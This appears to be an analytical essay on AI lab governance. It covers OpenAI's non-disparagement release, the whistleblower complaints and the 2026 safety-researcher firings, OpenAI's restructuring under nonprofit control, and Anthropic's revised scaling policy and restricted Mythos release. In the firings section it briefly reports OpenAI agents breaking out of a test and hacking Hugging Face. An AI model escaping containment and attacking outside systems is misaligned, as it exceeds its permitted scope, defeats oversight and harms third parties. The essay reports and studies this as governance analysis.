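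### What the release covered

OpenAI's statement to CNBC, which Quartz reproduces, made an exception for cases in which "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people with lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated such a clause, and they may also know the most. OpenAI didn't say how many mutual agreements there were, and Bloomberg reported only that the release covered "a majority" of past employees.

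Former employees released from OpenAI's non-disparagement terms still had confidentiality duties, so they could call the company reckless but not publish the internal test results or emails that might prove it.

The promise about vested units also left open whether former staff could sell them. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could sell only when it organised a sale, and its corporate documents gave it discretion over who took part. Vox asked whether it would use that power against former staff. OpenAI replied that they had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. That reply addressed people who join competitors, but not whether OpenAI might exclude a critic who had refused to sign. The same documents allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero, although it promised in its 23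 May message not to cancel vested units.

Some former employees wondered whether a message from the company was legally binding. After sending it, OpenAI would probably struggle to enforce the old clause in court, but people with millions at stake might not want to take that risk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted seven people who had publicly reported that the terms didn't bind them. Kokotajlo had never signed, and three others had either not signed or never received the agreement, so the release might have freed only three of the seven. Others may have been freed but seen no reason to announce it.

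### The complaint to the securities regulator

The reversal did not satisfy one or more anonymous whistleblowers, whose lawyers wrote on 1 July 2024 to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, about a formal complaint they had filed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024), the complaint alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive federal rights, including the right to the reward that the SEC can pay for useful tips. The whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate the old agreements and to check that the company's corrections met SEC rules.

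Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned for whistleblowers for years, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI and requested records. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, asked for copies of the new ones, and asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. The complaint has not led to any publicly known penalty.

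The May concession counts for less if OpenAI gave up terms it could not legally enforce. Companies may not use contracts to stop people reporting violations to the SEC, so if the whistleblowers were right that OpenAI's agreements did this, it had a legal duty to remove those terms. A court might also have refused to enforce the threat to vested equity, which a California employment lawyer described to Vox as "egregious and unusual". But most departing employees had signed, which suggests that the threat worked whether or not it was enforceable.

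### What silence was worth

OpenAI gave up some control over former staff, but the concession didn't delay a model, lose a customer or put off an investor. CNBC reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing non-solicitation terms, which affect competition for talent because they prevent people who leave from recruiting their old colleagues. Former employees of AI labs often start or join competitors, as former technology chief Mira Murati later did with Thinking Machines Lab. But California law is hostile to non-solicitation terms, so OpenAI probably gave up little that it could have enforced.

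Releasing former employees from restrictions in their exit agreements could have done OpenAI more harm if they had then revealed something that turned regulators or customers against the company. What they have said since gives some idea of how much harm it did.

Several of the best-known critics spoke out without relying on the release. Leike did so before it, as did Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who had never been bound by the clause and who called for better decision-making and accountability at the company. Kokotajlo, who told The New York Times in June that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, had refused to sign the exit agreement. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* still found few dramatic new allegations that month. Confidentiality duties may be one reason, since former employees who can't cite documents can give only general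 warnings.

The most damaging claim came later, in a deposition from Murati that was shown in court in 2026. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that, when asked about a time Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, she testified that she didn't believe he was telling the truth. Her testimony can't be attributed to the May 2024 release either, because she was answering lawyers' questions under threat of perjury.

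The release probably mattered more in organised campaigns, where the number of people speaking out matters more than any single revelation. "The OpenAI Files" drew on insider accounts, and former employees joined the campaign to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. Some of these people might have stayed quiet if speaking had put their savings at risk. OpenAI therefore gave up somewhat more than it seemed to in May 2024, though how much more is a guess. Former employees could now criticise the company, but it still controlled the evidence that would have made their criticism persuasive.

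OpenAI gave up a specific power that it had used for about five years, and no rival had to do the same. This counts against the sceptics' view that labs offer only vague pledges, commitments to things they already do, or rules that bind everyone. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that labs concede only when doing so doesn't put them at a competitive disadvantage, because it is hard to identify any such disadvantage to OpenAI.

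### The firings of October 2026

Two years later, a dispute tested how far the gain protected people who raise concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records for six days. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation.

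OpenAI and the three fired employees disagree about why they were dismissed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with evaluators. Balesni wrote that the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access because of earlier work. All three warned that the firings would frighten their former colleagues into silence. OpenAI replied that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

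Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) thought OpenAI had policed its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, they noted that Altman had praised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks before the firings. Their complaint about OpenAI's openness is fair, but outsiders can't tell whether the company had good grounds for the firings without knowing what the researchers shared. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to protect.

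The firings don't show that OpenAI broke its 2024 promise, which covered what people may say after they leave. The three researchers criticised the company publicly within about a week of losing their jobs. Before May 2024, former employees who had signed the standard agreement would have risked their vested equity by doing that. In firing the researchers, OpenAI used its power to dismiss current employees and its rules on confidential information, which the promise never limited.

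The law leaves much the same gap. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan's readers that California protects employees who take concerns to the government, law enforcement or their own management, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He doubted that the law should protect that second group. SB 53 added protections for AI workers, but only for warnings about catastrophic risks, which Sayidali and colleagues define as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. A bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect warnings to the authorities about any "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company had not broken a law.

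In a letter dated 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The promise would be a bigger concession than the one OpenAI made in 2024, when it gave up the exit clause, because it would limit the company's power over people who still have access to its secrets.

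## OpenAI's retreat on removing nonprofit control

OpenAI could release former staff from their exit agreements without upsetting any investor. Its plan to end nonprofit control involved far more money, because investors had made billions of dollars conditional on a restructuring. OpenAI appeared to put that money at risk when it abandoned part of the plan in May 2025. Sceptics say labs never make concessions of that kind, but whether the money was really at risk depends on what the investors had asked for.

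### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders estimated that they would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By OpenAI's own account (OpenAI, 2024), donors were not going to supply that much, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could share in the profits up to a cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

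The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its board could put that mission ahead of profit in any decision. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, notes that under the old structure, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the board could have kept AGI off the market. It also cites OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start helping it.

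### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI said it wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The new company would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the company and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

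The News International pointed out that the new legal form would not by itself have put the mission ahead of profit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports a related concern from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy. He thought decisions about prices and safety measures should serve the original mission, and worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the company free to become a "normal company" instead.

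OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but, at the scale of money it now needed, required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The caps were an obvious obstacle because they limited the reward for taking the large risk of buying into a company already worth $157 billion. Nonprofit control could also put investors off, because a board bound by a charitable mission might delay a product or refuse to sell it.

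Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors in the October 2024 round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that OpenAI had promised to become "a more traditional for-profit company". Neither account makes clear whether the nonprofit had to lose control for OpenAI to meet this condition.

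The Japanese technology investor SoftBank published more exact terms in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). On 31 March 2025, it agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from partners, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

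An economic waterfall is the set of rules for who receives a company's profits, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank's condition therefore covered the profit caps, but the announcement did not cover who should appoint OpenAI's directors. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, wrote that the deal had initially required OpenAI to become a fully for-profit corporation. SoftBank's published terms are narrower, although the contract may contain more. About $26.6 billion depended on some kind of restructuring. That included $20 billion from SoftBank and its partners, which the published terms did not make conditional on removing the nonprofit.

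### Who could stop it

The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had the power to take OpenAI to court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review on 9 October 2024, before the company had published its plan, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the deal. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states. Rob Bonta reviewed the plan for California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

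Either official could have hurt OpenAI without winning a lawsuit, because a case that lasted past SoftBank's deadline could have cut the investment by $20 billion. The investors' terms gave OpenAI strong reasons both to restructure and to settle with anyone who could delay the restructuring.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival lab, sued in August 2024, accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the charity he had helped fund. A court could in principle have awarded damages or undone the restructuring, but only slowly. In the spring of 2025 a judge dismissed some of his claims and sent others to trial in 2026. Musk also made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, which Altman rejected. The nonprofit's stake under the plan was reportedly worth about $30 billion at around that time, so the bid made it harder to argue that control of OpenAI was worth little.

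Meta also urged Bonta to block the plan. Both Meta and Musk stood to gain if OpenAI ran short of capital, whatever they thought about charity law. In this case, competition added to the pressure on OpenAI to make concessions, although sceptics expect it to make labs refuse them.

Former employees and scholars, who had no comparable power, appealed to the two attorneys general in April 2025 with Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. They also warned that Bonta and Jennings would lose their own authority to protect the public if the plan went ahead, which gave the two an institutional reason to act as well as a moral one.

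EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, also campaigned. As charities, its members were well placed to argue that assets built up under a charitable mission should stay charitable. But like the letter's signatories, the coalition depended on the attorneys general to put legal pressure on OpenAI.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, wrote that the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice later attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Companies and the officials pressing them don't usually agree this closely about why a company changed course.

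Altman told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, but Oreskovic plainly did not believe him. The denial is weak evidence because companies rarely credit an opponent who is still suing them. The influence of the civic leaders is also hard to separate from that of the officials they were lobbying.

OpenAI may also have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. If so, OpenAI had begun to see some advantage in nonprofit control nearly three months before the reversal, and it may have given up less than the December plan suggests. Pressure from the attorneys general could still have contributed, since Jennings's review had been under way since October.

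The revised plan changed less than the headlines implied. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the one key difference from the original was that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation and drop its profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. He wanted "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

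Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, and he still expected SoftBank's money. But O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, quote him as saying that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a fully normal company. Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, which was a fair description of who would formally be in charge but not of who would receive the profits.

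### What the October 2025 terms kept and lost

The attorneys general spent almost six more months negotiating. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed an agreement dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the deal. Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with both the December plan and the structure that preceded it:

| Term | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
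|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Nonprofit managed it | Nonprofit had only a minority shareholder's votes | Nonprofit alone appoints directors and can remove them; other shareholders can also remove some |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares; no profits above caps |
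| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not reserved | Not reserved |
| Promise to stop competing and assist another project | In the Charter | Not mentioned | Charter kept, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Attorneys general | Oversight through the nonprofit's control | Almost none over the company | Oversight of the nonprofit's powers and of 20 conditions |

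The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Oreskovic had asked in May whether new investors could dilute this control. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) is fairly reassuring on this point, because the right to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and doesn't shrink when the company sells ordinary stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, or to amend its governing documents in a way that singles out the Class N shares for harm.

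The Foundation has less control over removing directors. Other shareholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share counts equally in such a vote, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would have taken about nine-tenths of all the other shares. The required proportion falls whenever the company issues new stock and the Foundation's percentage shrinks. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares altogether.

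It is more doubtful that the Foundation would ever use its power against the company, because the two boards have almost the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance", but a parent organisation that supervises a company usually benefits from some separation from it. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year and annual training for directors who sit on both boards. The company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training, which is odd because it covers loyalty to the charity.

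Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 partly supports Weissman, since the old board tried to use its power and the staff overruled it.

The safety committee, which remains part of the Foundation, has the most specific power. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Not For Private Gain regarded the committee's approval right as the most important improvement on the December plan. However, the committee already existed, and an unpublished OpenAI board document from September 2024 defines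 its authority. In decisions about lobbying, pricing and other business that could also conflict with the mission, the directors still balance the mission against shareholders' profits.

The Foundation gained a much larger stake than OpenAI had reportedly considered in January 2025, but it lost its claim to profits above the caps. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the Foundation is probably better off with 26% of the shares than with 2% and a claim on extra profits that never arrive. If OpenAI earns the vast profits that the caps were designed for, the old terms would have sent nearly all the excess to the nonprofit, while the new ones leave most of it with other shareholders. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares, so outsiders can't tell how much of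 the loss the warrant makes up. Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when caution might serve the public better.

OpenAI refused to restore the nonprofit's authority over AGI, which would have been its greatest sacrifice. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that in the same deal, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that nonprofit governance of AGI "would have been a significant concession" because it would have been hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

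The Charter's promise to stop competing could be just as costly. The attorneys general did secure a commitment on the Charter, which a Delaware official called "one of the key concessions that we got". But California's agreement only requires OpenAI to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use. OpenAI hasn't said how it would decide whether another project was close enough to AGI, or safe enough, to deserve its help, so it would be difficult to persuade a court that the company had broken the promise.

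The attorneys general made it easier to enforce the other conditions. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own sole right to appoint directors. The notice gives Bonta time to sue but not a veto. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Some conditions serve other purposes, such as OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, which matters more to the state's economy than to the charity.

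### Money, litigation and the boards since then

Keeping nonprofit control may have lost OpenAI some investors or led to slightly worse terms, but it clearly didn't cut the company off from capital. SoftBank had approved its remaining $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). It paid that money on 26 December 2025 (SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025)). In February 2026 it committed another $30 billion, which would bring its ownership to about 13% (SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). By May, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

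Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. He wanted Altman off the board, an end to OpenAI's for-profit status and hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and that Musk's $38 million in donations came with no conditions.

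On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding and, according to Fortune (2026), suggested that an appeal would be difficult. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk told his followers he would appeal anyway.

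The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's new structure, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped. The ruling doesn't stop the attorneys general from enforcing the conditions they won in 2025, which rest on their own agreements with OpenAI.

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, to both of its boards. Critics had complained that the boards overlapped, and the two appointments increased that overlap. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, which OpenAI was then considering for as early as 2027. In September OpenAI ruled out a public share sale in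 2026.

Paul Christiano's appointment to the nonprofit's board that September did the opposite. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, also joined the board's safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over the next three years and thought developers should slow down where necessary. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise, and few people would be better qualified or less complacent.

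It is less clear whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director, which was due in late October 2026. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who don't sit on the company's board. Christiano would satisfy that as long as he stays off the company's board. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which, read literally, means that someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI described the condition similarly at the time, saying that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. Christiano didn't say whether his appointment was meant to fulfil the requirement.

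A public share sale would bring in many shareholders with no particular attachment to the mission, and the new stock would probably reduce the Foundation's percentage. The Foundation could still choose directors through its Class N shares, but the other shareholders could more easily gather the votes to remove them.

### A forced retreat or a change of form

Officials who could block the deal seem to have forced OpenAI into a real retreat on control. The October terms differ from the December plan on exactly the points that Jennings listed as her priorities. Without pressure from the attorneys general, it is hard to see why OpenAI would have accepted a safety committee outside the company that can stop a release, directors who must ignore profit on safety questions, or an agreement that a state can enforce in court. Wanting protection from Musk might explain the Foundation's power to appoint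 directors, but not the other terms.

People who see the outcome as a change of form that let OpenAI raise money can point to the end of the profit caps, the nonprofit's loss of authority over AGI, and the nearly identical boards. SoftBank had asked for a new division of profits and got one. The attorneys general wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly, and safety to take priority, but they didn't insist on keeping the caps. Each side got most of what it cared about, which helps explain why OpenAI raised more money than ever after a dispute that seemed to pit its mission against its funding.

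The public did well compared with the December plan but lost ground compared with OpenAI's previous structure. A company can make a compromise look generous by first demanding much more. There is no evidence that OpenAI inflated its December plan for this purpose, though, and former staff and the attorneys general had treated the prospect of losing nonprofit control as real.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears against the claim that labs concede only when doing so doesn't hurt their competitive position. OpenAI seemed to risk $20 billion by keeping the nonprofit in charge, but SoftBank's published terms required only a change to the profit rules. The immediate disadvantage was perhaps that raising money became somewhat harder.

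The concession could hurt OpenAI commercially later if the safety committee halted a model while rivals kept releasing theirs. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides when to stop. Most members of OpenAI's committee may also owe duties to the company, but an attorney general can in principle go to court if they allow a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons.

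## The view that competition stops a lab from conceding alone

Many people inside the labs think companies show so little restraint because they risk losing business to rivals. In their view, a lab that slows down alone falls behind without making its rivals' models any less dangerous, so it can make a concession that hurts its business only if its rivals have to make the same one.

Sceptics would agree that slowing down is bad for business, but people who hold this view also argue that slowing down alone could increase risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. If Anthropic is right, a lab that refuses to slow down alone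 may be protecting the public as well as its revenue.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

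The signatories included people who help decide how fast their companies move, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Many of the managers agreed with the statement, so it is hard to see it as staff putting pressure on reluctant managers.

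Some people make this argument more strongly than others. The statement mentions only pressure, which a company can resist. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have gone further. Semafor reported in February that they had suggested no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. An unwilling company could still change its mind, but one that can't slow down alone can't offer campaigners a slowdown until its rivals face the same limits.

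Critics pointed to this difference. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their complaints, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could in theory stop on its own. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a prominent signatory, partly agreed. He wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government became involved.

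### An example with two labs

A simple example shows why two labs might both race even if both would prefer to slow down. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for a lab, considering both its profits and the danger from AI.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

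Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. If Lab B slows, Lab A gets a payoff of 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to Lab B. Both labs therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

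Now suppose both labs pledge to slow down, and a lab caught breaking its pledge incurs a penalty of 3. If the probability of detection is *q*, a lab that races faces an expected penalty of 3*q*.

- If the other lab slows, racing brings 4 − 3*q* and slowing brings 3. Slowing is better when *q* is above 1/3. Neither lab then gains by breaking its pledge as long as it expects the other to keep its own, so mutual slowing is stable.
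- If the other lab races, racing brings 2 − 3*q* and slowing brings 0. Slowing is better when *q* is above 2/3. Each lab then does best by slowing, whatever the other does.

When *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do. At 1/2, for example, a lab should slow only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to slow as well. Two labs that are both willing to keep an agreement might still race because each expects the other to cheat.

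People who want labs to slow down together emphasize verification because it raises *q*. A pledge to hold back a model is much easier to check than a pledge to stop training one, because a release is public, while a training run takes place inside a company's data centres, where rivals can't see it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for setting a common pace.

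With a penalty of less than 1, racing would remain the better choice even if cheats were certain to be caught. A fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, would hardly deter a company that expected to earn billions from winning the race.

The example assumes that both labs would rather slow down together than race each other, which sceptics doubt. A lab that expects to win might prefer the race. It could still call for a binding agreement without giving anything up, as long as it thought one was unlikely.

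### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic once made the kind of promise that, on this view, competition prevents a lab from keeping. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures couldn't keep up. The commitment applied regardless of what other companies did and, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, covered deployment as well as development.

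Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new policy still includes a promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

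| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |

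Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or close behind, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce. Anthropic must also have clear or strong evidence before either promise applies, so uncertainty favours going ahead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

The two-lab example illustrates a good argument for making a promise conditional. If Lab A promises to slow down whatever happens, Lab B gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If Lab A promises to match Lab B, Lab B gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. The conditional promise gives Lab B a reason to slow down, provided it believes Lab A and each lab can see what the other is doing. Anthropic seems to have something like this in mind when it writes that such commitments may help avoid a "race to the bottom".

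Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons when it announced the change. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade anyone. Governments had also acted slowly, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

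Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by choosing easier safeguards, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

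These difficulties are real, but they alone don't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Under the old policy, if the company couldn't make a model safe enough, or couldn't tell whether it was safe, it would stop. Anthropic found stopping unacceptable because it expected others to continue. One of its executives told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

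Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. In May 2025 it had introduced its strictest safeguards so far, on its own and at what it called reasonable cost. So Anthropic kept its promise while doing so was manageable and withdrew the most demanding part before it fell due, as sceptics would have predicted.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post in his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't make.

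Anthropic can reply that it had always described the policy as a living document and that it openly announced and explained the change. It also accepted some new duties. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks of other companies' models, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

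But the critics have identified a problem with conditional promises too. A rival will slow down in response to Anthropic's promise only if it expects Anthropic to keep it. After February 2026, rivals had reason to suspect that Anthropic would rewrite a commitment that looked likely to become expensive.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after revising its policy, Anthropic withheld a finished model from general release without waiting for other labs to do the same. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

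Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

The restriction also weakens the claim that a lab can't reduce risk by acting alone. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, and defenders could start fixing them before Anthropic sold such a capable model to the public. This would have achieved little if a rival had released a model equally good at hacking the next day, but even a few weeks' head start was useful.

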